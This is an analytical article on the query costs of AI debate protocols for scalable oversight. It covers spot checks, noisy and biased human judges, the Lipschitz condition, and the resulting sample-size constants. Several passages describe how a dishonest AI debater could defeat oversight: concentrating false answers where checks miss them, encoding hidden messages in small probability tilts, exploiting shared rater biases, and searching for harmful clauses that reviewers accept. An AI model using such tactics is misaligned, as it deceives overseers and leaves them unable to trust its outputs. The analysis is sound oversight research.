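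These two protocols need fewer human answers but don't necessarily save the judge's own time, which includes a term proportional to ε times the number of questions in the plan times the circuit's depth. For 40,000 questions and ε = 1%, that term is 400 times the depth, before other factors.

### How common are robust tasks?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. They leave open how to turn this idea into a theorem and which realistic tasks would qualify.

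The argument suits the caffeine review, where pooling many trials dilutes the effect of any one of them. It doesn't suit the legal contract that opens the paper, because one bad clause can make the whole contract bad. The redundancy the paper describes wouldn't help much either. Suppose the plan calls for five raters on each of a contract's 5,000 clauses, or 25,000 answers. Majority voting protects the verdict against any two wrong answers but not against three on the same clause, so ε is 2/25,000. Spot checking then takes 2/ε = 25,000 answers, as many as the plan itself. Extra raters protect against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest A would concentrate its false answers on the clause it wanted to hide.

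### An oracle with algebraic structure

The remaining protocol needs only one oracle query and doesn't require robustness, but it assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). A commits to two polynomials, G for the questions the plan asks and F for the answers, and proves that the plan leads to "yes" with those questions and answers. The judge then picks a random element u of the field, A reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

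A single false answer among 400 makes F differ from the true polynomial. The two can agree on at most S·d points, where S is the size of the circuit and d here is the degree of the oracle. With a million gates, a degree of 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false F passes with probability about 3 in 10^30, assuming A can't break the cryptography.

This restores the algebraic method behind the classical theorems, but it again requires an oracle that can answer at arbitrary points in the field. G(u) will almost never correspond to a real study, so a human rater couldn't answer the single query. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since a standard construction turns any table of yes-or-no entries into a polynomial of low degree. Evaluating that polynomial at the random point in general requires every entry in the table. They present the result as a step towards oracles that simple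 machine-learning models could learn.

The table compares the oracle query counts proved by Chen and colleagues with the count for debate when the oracle's answers are fixed. The tilde over O means that logarithmic factors are omitted.

| Protocol | Oracle queries by the judge | What the task must provide | Computing power of a dishonest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with cross-examination | O(1), at most one in the proof | A capable opponent and a complete transcript | Unlimited |
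| Single system, questions fixed in advance | O(σ/ε) | ε-robust computation | Unlimited |
| Single system, questions in d levels | Õ(σd/ε) | ε-robust computation | Unlimited |
| Single system with a hashed record | O(1/ε), with 2/ε in the proof | ε-robust computation | Polynomial time |
| Single system, algebraic oracle | 1 | Oracle is a polynomial of low degree | Polynomial time |

For a robust task, a weak or colluding B can't undermine spot checks, and a developer might reasonably collect 200 human answers to get that protection. Spot checks are weakest when A proposes its own plan. A plan with 30 steps usually fails if any one step is unsound, so checking it is not a robust computation. Without an opponent, the judge has to ask people about nearly all 30 steps, and the number grows with the length of the plan. With a capable B, the judge asks people only about the one step that B disputes.

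## What happens to the count when human judges disagree?

One human answer can settle a disputed step only if everyone the judge might ask would give the same answer. Suppose 75% of qualified raters would call study 217 flawed and the rest would call it sound. A writes "flawed", B disputes the entry, and the judge asks one rater. A loses a quarter of the time, even though most raters agree with A. With 400 studies to choose from, a dishonest B could pick the one that divides raters most evenly and win about half its debates against an honest A.

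Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgment first among the shortcomings of earlier debate theory. They model it with a stochastic oracle, which answers each question by returning the answer of a randomly chosen person. Developers already make a similar assumption when they train language models on human ratings.

Randomness also changes what the debaters argue about. If the researcher ran the caffeine review twice with different raters, the review might find a benefit the first time and none the second. Debater A therefore claims that the plan, carried out with randomly chosen raters, answers "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The claim counts as false if the plan answers "yes" less than one-third of the time.

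### How small errors add up

Because no single verdict on study 217 is right, A has to state what share of raters would call it flawed. The judge can only estimate that share by asking a sample of raters, and so has to accept figures that are slightly off. Over a long plan, these small errors can reverse the conclusion.

Under the plan, each clause of a 5,000-clause contract goes to one rater, and the contract passes if nobody objects. If 99.995% of raters would accept each clause, the contract passes 78% of the time. If 99.975% would accept each clause, it passes only 29% of the time. A's claim is true in the first case and false in the second, though the acceptance rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points per clause.

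A judge who asked 4,000 people about one clause would expect one objection in the bad case and 0.2 in the good one. Reliably telling the two cases apart would take tens of thousands of answers about that clause, several times as many as the plan uses for the whole contract. A dishonest A could overstate every clause's acceptance rate by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and a bad contract would pass.

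Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in general, changes of order 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up over a T-step computation to a change in the final probability that doesn't shrink as T grows.

### The Lipschitz condition

To rule out such plans, they require the final answer to be insensitive to small changes in the raters' probabilities. A plan M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

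|P[M with O′ answers yes on x] − P[M with O answers yes on x]| < K · max over z of |P[O′(z) = 1] − P[O(z) = 1]|.

Here z ranges over the questions the plan could ask people. If the share of yes answers to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the plan's chance of answering "yes" changes by less than K percentage points.

Every plan of T steps satisfies the condition for some K of order T. If we replace the oracle's answers one at a time, each replacement changes the plan's chance of "yes" by at most the change in that answer's probability, and there are at most T replacements. The contract is close to this worst case, with K at about 4,400 for 5,000 clauses.

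Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a poll. If the plan reports the average answer, shifting everyone's probability of saying yes by one point shifts the average by at most one point, so K is about 1. If the plan reports whether an odd number of people said yes, a small shift in those probabilities can change the result far more. Suppose all 400 people polled are certain to say no, so the number of yes answers is always zero, which is even. If each person instead says yes 1% of the time, the number is odd almost exactly half the time. They argue that asking for this second statistic is almost meaningless anyway, because one person's mistake reverses it.

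Majority votes fall in between, and their K depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a plan asks 400 questions and answers "yes" if most of the replies are yes. K is about 4 if 70% of raters would say yes to each question, and about 15 if only 52% would. Li and colleagues give an extreme case, where 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion and one bad paper overturns it. Their protocol lets B win by showing that A's argument is this sensitive, but the protocol for noisy judges does not. The developer has to know K before the debate starts, because K determines how precisely the judge must measure. If the developer sets K too low, A can make errors that change the conclusion and still win.

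The Lipschitz condition requires a plan to withstand a small change to all of its answers, whereas single-system protocols need a plan that withstands any change to a small fraction of them. The contract as written meets neither condition. Asking several raters about each clause did not help with spot checks, but it does help in a debate. If five raters vote on each clause and the majority decides, K for the good contract falls from about 4,400 to about 25. With fifteen raters it falls to about 6. The additional votes take no human time, because the debaters predict them.

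DeepMind's researchers used a slightly weaker condition when they checked the theorem in Lean. The Lean version fixes the input, so the plan has to be stable only on the question under debate. DeepMind says this strengthens the result a little.

### What the theorem promises

For a K-Lipschitz plan of T steps with questions of up to l bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which:

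- the honest debater runs in O(K²T log T) time,
- the judge runs in O(K² + l log T) time,
- the judge puts O(K²) questions to people,
- completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5.

Q is constant only if K is. On their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem informally as requiring O(1) human judgments for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve, and they omit K. For the contract with one rater per clause, K² is about 19 million.

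According to the paper, the theorem saves human judgments only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. If K is as large as √T, then K² is as large as T, and the judge might as well carry out the plan with real raters. Comparing K² with T also favors debate, because most steps in a plan don't consult anyone. The caffeine review may take a million steps, but only 400 of them are human verdicts, so K has to be below 20 for debate to save any judgments, even before counting the constant factors that O(K²) leaves out. A majority vote over 400 evenly divided questions has a K of about 16. For n such questions, K is about 0.8√n, so K² is about 0.64n and debate saves almost nothing, however many questions there are.

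The Lean summary gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. An honest A defending a true claim may therefore lose two debates in five, and the soundness figure is how often B wins when A's claim is false. Irving (2023), replying to a question from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, said that these figures are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. The developer can run repetitions to widen the gap, but each one may need another O(K²) answers.

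The theorem gives no guarantee when the plan answers "yes" between one-third and two-thirds of the time. If the review finds a benefit in 55% of runs, the researcher could redefine the plan as the majority result of 21 runs, which would find a benefit about 68% of the time. But the new plan's K could be up to 3.7 times as large, and its Q up to about 14 times.

### The protocol step by step

A no longer writes out the whole transcript at once. The debaters build it together, one entry at a time, with 1 standing for yes and 0 for no:

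1. A states p, the probability that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. A and B each contribute a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which gives z.
3. The next entry is 1 if z is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. B either accepts the step or aborts the debate, claiming that A broke the rules.
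5. If B aborts, the judge puts the disputed question to m = 192 D² ln 100 randomly chosen people, where D is 150K rounded up. If the share who say yes differs from p by 1/(4D) or more, B wins. Otherwise A wins.
6. If B never aborts, the last entry of the transcript decides the debate.

The judge asks people questions only in step 5, and only if the disputed step is a human verdict, so it asks at most O(K²) questions per debate.

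Step 2 stops A from choosing convenient outcomes. Suppose raters are split 75 to 25 on each of 40 studies. If A wrote the entries itself, it could correctly state 75% each time and then write whichever verdict suited its conclusion. Some raters would give each of these verdicts, so B could not point to any entry as false.

Neither debater controls the outcome of the joint draw. If A contributes 0.62 and B contributes 0.91, the sum is 1.53 and z is 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed". As long as one of the two numbers is random and the other debater can't see it, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Cross-examination keeps the numbers hidden, because a separate copy of each debater supplies its number. The Lean version takes the random number from an outside source.

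### An abort over one study

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate step 5 with the caffeine review. A decides to exclude a study and states that three-quarters of people would find a clear methodological flaw in it. Suppose the study is number 217 and K is 1. Then D is 150 and the judge's tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

If B predicts that only 60% of raters would call the study flawed, it aborts. The judge then sends the study and the alleged flaw to a sample of raters that runs into the millions even at K = 1. If about 60% of them say "flawed", A loses the whole debate, even if the rest of its work was perfect. If 75.1% say "flawed", A wins because its figure was within tolerance, but at 75.3% it would lose.

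B is challenging A's figure, so B would win for the same reason if the random draw in step 3 had recorded the study as sound. B can't win by showing that the study really is sound, because the raters' answers define the correct figure.

A's figure must pass checks by B and the judge, which use different tolerances. The last column gives these tolerances in percentage points for K = 1.

| Quantity | Size | At K = 1 |
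|---|---|---|
| Largest error an honest A allows itself | 1/(8D) | 0.08 |
| Gap between A's figure and the raters' answers at which A loses | 1/(4D) | 0.17 |
| Gap between A's figure and B's own estimate at which an honest B aborts | 1/(2D) | 0.33 |
| Error in A's figure that an honest B almost always challenges | 3/(4D) | 0.50 |

To reach this precision, each honest debater samples its own predictions of human answers 192 D² ln(100T) times at every step. With a million steps, that is four times as many samples per step as the judge would take. The debaters need more because they have to be right at all T steps, while the judge measures only one, which is why log T appears in the debaters' running time but not in Q.

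The debaters' predictions must be accurate as well as numerous. If 75.0% of raters would call study 217 flawed and an honest A predicts 74.7%, a dishonest B with better predictions can abort at that study and win. The same is true of an error that large on any of the 400 studies. Larger values of K require even more precision.

### Why the sample grows with the square of D

The share of yes answers in a random sample varies around the true share, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If 75% of all raters would say "flawed", the share in a sample of 100 is typically off by about 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000 raters, a hundred times as many, the error is ten times smaller, about 0.43 points. Measuring a share to within about 1/D therefore takes on the order of D² answers.

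The factor of 192 comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the chance of a large sampling error. In the form the proof uses, the chance that the share measured from N answers is off by s or more is below 2e^(−s²N/3). The judge allows a gap of 1/(4D), and an honest A's figure may be off by up to 1/(8D), so the judge's own measurement may be off by another 1/(8D) before it wrongly rejects A. Setting s = 1/(8D) makes the bound 2e^(−N/(192 D²)). With N = 192 D² ln 100, this equals 2/100, so the judge wrongly rejects an honest A less than 2% of the time.

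D in turn is proportional to K, because small errors at many steps can all shift the final answer in the same direction, and K measures how far they can shift it. If K doubles, the judge has to measure twice as precisely, which means asking four times as many people.

### Why the honest side usually wins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof treats A's figures as the answers of an imaginary oracle that says yes to each question in the plan with exactly the probability A stated. Because z is truly random, the transcript is just what the plan would produce if it consulted this oracle instead of real people. If every figure is within 1/D of the true share, the Lipschitz condition implies that the plan's chance of answering "yes" differs between the imaginary oracle and real people by less than K/D, which is at most 1/150. This bound holds even if A makes many small errors, all in the same direction.

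Suppose first that the claim is true and A is honest. With real raters, the plan answers "yes" at least two-thirds of the time.

A's sampling keeps each figure within 1/(8D) of the true share, except with probability 1/(50T) per step. Over T steps, all the figures are that accurate with probability at least 0.98. If B never aborts, the transcript then ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3 − 1/150 = 0.66.

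If B aborts, A wins at least 98% of the time, because A's figure is accurate and the judge rarely mismeasures. A dishonest B can watch the transcript and choose when to abort, but aborting helps it only when A is almost certain to win anyway. The proof works backwards from the last step and assumes that B makes the better choice for itself at each step. B's option to abort at worst multiplies A's chance of winning by another 0.98. A's overall chance is therefore at least 0.66 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.63, which is above 3/5.

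Now suppose the claim is false and B is honest. With real raters, the plan answers "yes" at most a third of the time. A can err by any amount it likes at each step, and the proof considers three ranges:

- If the error is below 3/(8D), B almost never aborts by mistake. The chance is under 1/(50T) per step and so under 2% for the whole debate. The transcript continues as a run with the imaginary oracle.
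- If the error is between 3/(8D) and 3/(4D), B may or may not abort. If it does, the judge rejects A's figure at least 98% of the time. If it doesn't, the error is still below 1/D, so the imaginary oracle is still close enough to the real one.
- If the error is 3/(4D) or more, B aborts except with probability 1/(50T), and the judge then rejects A's figure at least 98% of the time. A wins less than 4% of the time after such a lie.

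B can't measure the true share exactly, so no rule could make it abort for every error above a certain size and for none below it. The middle range exists because B can safely either abort or continue when the error is that size.

A's chance of winning is at most 2/5. This is the sum of 1/3 for the plan itself, 1/150 for the imaginary oracle, 1/25 for getting away with a large lie and 1/50 for B's mistaken aborts.

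The protocol as written needs two small repairs for this argument to hold. The judge's tolerance also applies to steps that consult no human, so A could state a probability slightly below 1 for every correct sum, and over a million sums some would come out wrong. K doesn't limit this damage because it covers only errors about human answers. The judge can prevent these errors by requiring a probability of exactly 0 or 1 at every step that is pure computation.

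A plan may also include the same question twice. If it does, A could state a different share each time, but the imaginary oracle can have only one share per question. In the code Irving posted for the Lean version, each query includes the whole transcript so far, so no two queries are the same.

### What A can do within the tolerance

The proof shows that small errors by A don't change who wins, but A can still use them to send messages. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a debater that tilts its stated probabilities slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. Small tilts don't change its chance of winning, and the information they reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the caffeine review, a million tiny tilts could convey a message that no single entry reveals.

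As a partial remedy, the paper also has B check A's figures over a sliding window of rounds, where a persistent tilt is easier to see. This narrows the range of tilts that A can use undetected, but it gives the judge more work.

### Raters who influence one another

All these counts depend on the oracle's answers being independent. In the model, every query draws a new random answer, even if it repeats an earlier query from the plan or the judge. The people in the judge's sample therefore have to be chosen separately at random, and they can't confer or share some circumstance that sways them all.

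Even slight dependence between raters keeps the protocol from reaching its intended precision. Suppose raters come from one agency whose guidelines change from week to week, so that any two answers in a sample have a correlation of 0.01. Because the error is the same for everyone in the sample, the measured share will typically be off by about 4.3 percentage points however many raters the judge asks, which is no better than asking 100 independent people. With K = 1, an honest A that stated the correct share would fail the judge's test about 97% of the time.

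Independent judgments can also lead the plan to a different answer than many single reviewers would reach. Suppose half of all raters would call all 40 contested studies flawed, and the other half would call them all sound. The oracle picks a new person for each study, so it excludes about 20 of the 40 in each run. A researcher working alone would exclude all or none. If caffeine seems to help only when all 40 studies are included, half of these researchers would find a benefit, but the plan would almost never find one. A debate could therefore correctly reject the claim that caffeine helps, even though half of all careful reviewers would endorse it.

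A share of 75% also doesn't explain why raters disagree. They may apply different standards, or a quarter of them may have missed something in the methods section. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better model might distinguish inherent randomness from lack of knowledge.

### When A writes the plan

The witness version for noisy judges has the same bounds. If the claim is true, some plan and justification must pass the check at least two-thirds of the time. If it is false, every plan A could propose must fail at least two-thirds of the time. The proof reuses the argument for a plan supplied in advance, as it does with fixed answers.

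For each justification in the caffeine review, A states what share of raters would accept it. If A says 99% would accept excluding studies shorter than six weeks and B expects 80%, B aborts and the judge asks the raters.

Checking a plan tends to make K large, because a plan usually fails if any one of its steps does. Suppose the check asks one rater about each of 30 justifications and rejects the plan after any objection. If 99% of raters would accept each justification, the plan passes 74% of the time. But K is about 26, so K² is about 680, and asking people about all 30 justifications would take far fewer answers than that. The check is also strict, since a plan passes only 21% of the time if 95% of raters would accept each justification. With a majority vote of five raters on each justification, the plan with 99% acceptance passes almost every time, and K falls to about 4.4.

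The theorem also assumes that the check is K-Lipschitz whatever plan A proposes. A dishonest A might propose a review whose result depends on a close vote between 50 and 49 papers, where K is much larger than the judge's sample allows for. The researcher would have to instruct the check to reject such plans, or use a rule like the one that lets B win by showing that an argument is too sensitive.

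## How large is the constant once numbers are put in?

In the protocol for noisy judges, the judge settles a disputed step by asking m = 192 D² ln 100 people, where D is 150K rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the formula but no totals, so the figures below are calculated from it. For K = 1, D is 150, and the judge needs 19.9 million answers to a single question. At one minute per answer, that is about 330,000 hours, or a year's work for 166 people.

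The paper's introduction describes the possibility of training on a whole contract while showing a rater only a small, fixed number of sentences. With noisy raters, the disputed passage may still be one sentence, but the judge has to collect 19.9 million rater judgments of it.

No field has that many qualified reviewers. Suppose 1,000 people are competent to judge caffeine trials. In the model, each answer comes from a reviewer picked at random, so each person would face the question about study 217 roughly 20,000 times. If each reviewer always repeated their own answer, asking everyone once would reveal the exact share, and 1,000 answers would settle the dispute whatever K is. A would then have to predict the vote almost exactly. At K = 1, its figure could be off by one reviewer but not by two. If reviewers might answer differently on another day, their answers are random again and a larger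 sample is needed.

### Which constants to trust

The 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference paper give the same values for D and m. Both warn that the Lean version uses different constants, and that a reader in doubt should trust those. The figure of 19.9 million therefore applies to the printed protocol, and anyone running the protocol should take the constants from the code. Nothing suggests that anyone tuned the Lean constants either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they wrote the formalisation mainly to learn Lean, and Irving called the paper "just a baby step" when he announced it.

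The printed proof also contains a small error. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the judge's chance of wrongly rejecting an honest A, they divide the sample size by 48D², but their Chernoff bound gives 192D². The theorem still holds because m is large enough for the correct divisor. A reader who relied on the 48 would conclude that a quarter of the sample is enough.

### How much of the constant comes from the proof

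A sharper inequality reduces the number of answers needed to less than a quarter. The proof bounds the chance of a sampling error of s or more by 2e^(−s²N/3), where N is the number of answers. For yes-or-no answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2e^(−2s²N). The exponent is six times as large, so the judge needs a sixth as many answers for the same confidence, or 3.3 million at K = 1.

Loosening the judge's tolerance reduces the number of human answers further. The judge measures to within 1/(8D) to allow for the honest debaters' own sampling errors. But the debaters' samples take no human time, so they can sample until those errors are negligible. B can then challenge only errors of 1/D or more, since the proof allows A errors up to that size, and the judge can reject any figure that differs from its sample by 1/(2D) or more. The judge's margin is then four times as wide, so it needs a sixteenth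 as many answers, or about 207,000. This change makes the protocol depend more heavily on the quality of the predictions, because extra sampling doesn't help a debater whose model of the raters is wrong.

The factor of 150 in D is also larger than necessary. It keeps the combined effect of A's small errors on the plan's answer below 1/150, or 0.7 percentage points. With D = 15K, the effect could reach 6.7 points, so an honest A would win at least 57% of the time instead of 60%, and a dishonest A at most 46% instead of 40%. The honest side would still win more often than not, with a sample 100 times smaller.

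| Version of the protocol | Answers per dispute | At K = 1 | Honest A wins at least | Dishonest A wins at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 192 (150K)² ln 100 | 19.9 million | 60% | 40% |
| With Hoeffding's inequality | 32 (150K)² ln 100 | 3.3 million | 60% | 40% |
| And with near-exact predictions by the debaters | 2 (150K)² ln 100 | 207,000 | 60% | 40% |
| And with D = 15K | 2 (15K)² ln 100 | 2,070 | 57% | 46% |

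Only the first row is a published theorem. The others come from redoing its proof with different constants. Together, these changes cut the count by a factor of nearly 10,000, so 19.9 million is a poor estimate of how many answers a carefully designed protocol of this kind would need.

The K² remains in every row, and removing it would take a different protocol. Later papers by the same group instead addressed errors that are hard to locate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) and the number of bits a judge reads (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026).

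### When debate saves answers

The judge could ignore the debaters and carry out the plan with real raters, using one answer for each human question in the plan. The result would be right at least two-thirds of the time, slightly better than the 60% that the theorem guarantees. Debate therefore saves answers only if the plan contains more than m human questions, and m is about 20 million at K = 1 with the published constants.

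The right T to compare with m is the one in the Lean version, where DeepMind counts only oracle queries as time.

For other values of K, the break-even point is about 19.9 million times K². K must be greater than 1/3 if the plan's conclusion depends on the raters at all. In that case, some other set of opinions would reverse the conclusion, moving the plan's chance of "yes" from above two-thirds to below one-third. That is a change of more than a third, while the share of raters who say yes to any question can change by at most 1. D is therefore at least 51 and m at least 2.3 million.

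The caffeine review asks 400 questions, so one dispute under the published protocol takes at least 5,700 times as much human time as doing the whole review by hand. The leanest version in the table lowers the minimum to 332 answers, but only if K is at most 0.4, which means the review's conclusion hardly depends on what the raters think. At K = 1, the leanest version needs 2,070 answers, so the researcher would do better to ask about all 400 studies.

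### What K is for common kinds of plan

Chains, where every answer has to be yes, are the worst case. For the contract with one rater per clause, whose K is about 4,400, the published formula requires 385 trillion answers about one clause, while checking the entire contract directly takes 5,000 answers. The gap grows with longer chains, because doubling the length doubles the number of answers needed for the direct check but roughly quadruples m.

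K is small for majority votes. Suppose a plan asks 100,000 questions and reports the majority answer, and 75% of the answers would be yes. That is 0.25 above one half, and every rater's chance of saying yes has to fall by about that much before the result flips, so K is just under 4. The published formula gives D = 600 and m = 318 million.

But the judge can settle such a vote without a debate by picking 37 of the 100,000 questions at random, putting each to one person and taking the majority, which by Hoeffding's inequality is right at least 99% of the time. With a margin of g, random sampling takes about 2.3/g² answers, and K is about 1/g, so the published protocol takes 19.9 million/g². At every margin, the published protocol needs 8.6 million times as many answers as random sampling, and even the leanest version needs 900 times as many.

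Some plans have a small K because older answers have less influence on the result. Suppose a plan revises a running score after each answer, and each answer counts 10% less than the one after it. The influences add up to at most 10, so K is 10 however many questions the plan asks. Here too the judge can use fewer human judgments, by accepting A's score just before the last 50 questions without checking it and asking people only those 50. The earlier answers can shift the result by at most about five percentage points.

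Debate is most useful for plans where any one item can ruin the result and a panel of raters decides each item. Spot checks fail on such plans, and the panel keeps K small without using human time. For a good contract, K falls from about 6 with 15 raters per clause to about 2.2 with 1,001, close to the limit of 2 for a majority rule.

| Plan | Answers if people do it all | K | m, published | m, leanest version | Cheaper check without debate |
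|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on 100,000 questions, 75% yes | 100,000 | 4 | 318 million | 33,000 | 37 random questions |
| Running score in which old answers fade | Any number | 10 | 2 billion | 207,000 | The last 50 questions |
| Contract, 1 rater per clause | 5,000 | 4,400 | 385 trillion | 40 billion | Read it all |
| Contract, 15 raters per clause | 75,000 | 6 | 716 million | 75,000 | Read it all |
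| Contract, 1,001 raters per clause | 5 million | 2.2 | 96 million | 10,000 | Read it all with a smaller panel |

A developer without debaters would never pay for 1,001 raters per clause, so the fair comparison is between the 10,000 answers in the last row and the 75,000 that a panel of 15 raters per clause would give. With the smallest constants, debate needs about a seventh as many answers as the panel, and its advantage grows with the length of the document because K barely changes. With the published constants, debate needs fewer answers than the panel only for documents with more than about six million clauses, which is the size of a large codebase rather than a contract.

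Two things weaken this case. First, K depends on how divided people are about the worst clause. If 60% of raters would reject it, a modest shift in opinion would let the contract through, and K is about 7.5 even with 1,001 raters. The developer has to set K high enough for such contracts, which makes m about twelve times as large as for the good one. Second, a majority rule is a different standard from the original one. If only 30% of lawyers would notice a trap in a clause, a large panel will almost always pass it, while the plan with one rater per clause would reject the contract at least 30% of the time.

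### How often the judge has to ask

All these figures are for a debate that reaches the judge. The O(K²) bound is a worst case, and the average number of human judgments per debate is m times the fraction of debates in which B aborts over a human verdict.

When both debaters follow the honest strategies, B aborts in only a small fraction of debates. The proof limits the chance of a bad estimate to 1/(50T) per step for each debater, which adds up to at most 4% over T steps and two debaters. If B aborted in 4% of debates at K = 1, the average would be about 800,000 answers per debate.

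The true rate under the paper's assumptions is far lower. B aborts only if its estimate and A's differ by at least 1/(2D), so at least one of them must be off by at least 1/(4D). By the paper's Chernoff bound, the chance of an error that large is at most 2/(100T)⁴ per estimate. Over a million steps, the chance that honest debaters ever bring a dispute to the judge is therefore below 1 in 10²⁵.

This assumes that both debaters predict human answers from the same, correct distribution and differ only by sampling error. Real models' predictions would also differ because of differences in their contexts or training. At K = 1, if the debaters' predictions differ by a third of a percentage point on one study in a hundred, 98% of debates over 400 studies will reach the judge.

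A dishonest B can also force questions whenever it likes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the training game so that A's payoff is its probability of winning and B's payoff is one minus that probability, so a failed challenge is no worse for B than any other loss. In the caffeine review, everything after the last verdict about a flaw is arithmetic. Once A has written that verdict, B can do the arithmetic, see that the conclusion will be "yes", and abort on the small chance that the judge's sample comes out wrong. If the claim is true, this situation arises in at least two-thirds of debates.

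A model that had learned to abort whenever it was losing would also do damage after training. The paper's rule for a deployed system is to trust A's output as long as B does not abort or point out a flaw, so this habit would cast doubt on most true answers.

A small penalty for failed challenges, transferred from B to A, would remove B's incentive to challenge honest claims and keep the game zero-sum. By the proof's bounds, a baseless challenge to an honest A succeeds less than 2% of the time, so a penalty of a little over 2% of the prize would make B lose on average. An honest B would still challenge real lies, because it wins those disputes at least 98% of the time.

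### Disputes over large lies

The published judge always draws the full sample, even when the answer becomes obvious early. Suppose A says that 75% of raters would call study 217 flawed and the true share is 60%. After 300 answers the typical sampling error is under three percentage points, so the judge could already tell that A's figure is wrong.

When A's figure is right, a judge who tests only that figure needs the whole sample to confirm it. The developer could fix this by requiring B to state its own figure when it aborts, so that the judge decides which of the two is closer to the truth. If A's figure is 75%, B's is 60% and one of them is right, about 400 answers give 98% confidence. If the figures differ by only a third of a percentage point, the judge needs about 830,000 answers.

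This rule doesn't lower the worst case by itself, because a dishonest debater can always keep its figure close to the true one. But it makes the number of judgments needed to settle a dispute proportional to 1/gap², so crude lies and crude objections take few judgments to resolve. The published proof doesn't cover this rule. The judge would reward the less wrong of two wrong figures, and the proof would need an extra argument that this does no harm.

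### Raising 60% to 99%

Raising the theorem's 60% to 99% by majority vote takes about 130 debates, though Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 99% only after about 230.

If the losing side forces a dispute in every debate, 130 debates at K = 1 take 2.6 billion answers, and 230 take 4.6 billion. The leanest version has a smaller winning margin, so it needs about 400 repetitions, and the developer must accept A's claim only if A wins more than 52% of them. But each dispute takes so many fewer answers that the total is only about 830,000.

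Much of the constant comes from the plan, not the debate. The theorem allows plans that are right only two-thirds of the time, and a more careful judge can't make one run of such a plan more reliable. If the plan is right 99% of the time, an honest A wins about 94% of debates and an honest B about 92%, so five debates are enough for 99% reliability.

The researcher can make an unreliable plan reliable by having the debaters run it 45 times and report the majority answer. The repetition itself takes no extra human time, but it makes K up to 3.5 times as large and m up to 12 times as large. Five debates then take as many answers as 60 of the original disputes, less than half of 130.

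Repeated debates may also return to the same question. If B challenges study 217 every time, the judge can measure the raters' share once and reuse it. The debates are then no longer independent, since one unlucky sample would spoil them all. A sample about twice as large cuts the chance of an unlucky sample from 2% to 0.01%, so 130 disputes over one study need only slightly more judgments than two disputes sampled separately.

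## What if human judges are consistently wrong?

Every count so far is based on using the raters' answers as the standard of correctness, even when most raters are wrong. The protocol for noisy judges can therefore handle raters who disagree, but not a mistake that most of them make.

### Why more raters don't help

Suppose study 217 is sound but has an unusual design that some reviewers mistrust. If 20% of reviewers wrongly call it flawed, using the majority vote of 25 reviewers instead of a single reviewer cuts the chance of error from 20% to 0.04%. If 80% of reviewers make the mistake, it raises the chance of error from 80% to more than 99.9%.

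Asking one reviewer the same question repeatedly also breaks the noisy-judge theorem's assumption of independent answers. A reviewer with a settled opinion gives the same answer every time, so the measured share is 0% or 100%, and an honest A that correctly stated 80% loses either way. Reviewers who took the same training course, or raters from one agency, cause a milder version of the problem. If the whole profession shares the mistake, the draws are independent again and the theorem holds, but it guarantees agreement with the profession's mistaken view.

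*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can induce shared mistakes in human judges. Language models debated who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions, and each of 369 people judged one debate. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

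The study probably overstates the effect of a typical device, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training also selects for arguments that work. The participants judged whole debates, whereas the protocols ask a person one narrow question. Even then, A supplies the text that explains an alleged flaw. If A's wording moved raters by 8.6 points, A could truthfully state the higher share and survive any challenge.

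Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story used only one order, so differences in difficulty between stories may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, if each judge is right 41% of the time, a majority vote of 25 judges is right only about 18% of the time.

### One question, chosen by a debater

Suppose raters misjudge 0.1% of questions and a transcript has 10,000 steps judged by humans. On average, raters misjudge ten steps, and the chance that they misjudge none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A judge who picked one step at random would pick a misjudged one 0.1% of the time, but in a debate B picks the step and can choose a misjudged one.

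If A writes the right answer at every step, a dishonest B can name one of the ten that raters get wrong. The person sides with B, and A loses. If B has a 20% chance of recognising each of the ten, it finds at least one in 89% of debates. One wrong verdict decides the debate, whereas ten wrong verdicts would rarely change the result of a vote over 10,000 studies.

A can avoid this by writing what raters would say, including their mistakes, as the honest strategy in the 2024 protocols requires. B then has no entry to attack, but the transcript contains ten wrong verdicts, the same ones that a full review by those raters would produce. If a 10,000-clause contract has a single harmful clause and raters wrongly accept it, the contract is approved.

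When A also drafts the contract, it can search for such a clause. If raters wrongly accept 0.1% of harmful clauses, A needs to try about 1,000 versions on average to find one. It can do this without asking anyone, because the theorem assumes that debaters predict human answers accurately. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the similar concern that optimisation concentrates the mistakes in AI-written research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

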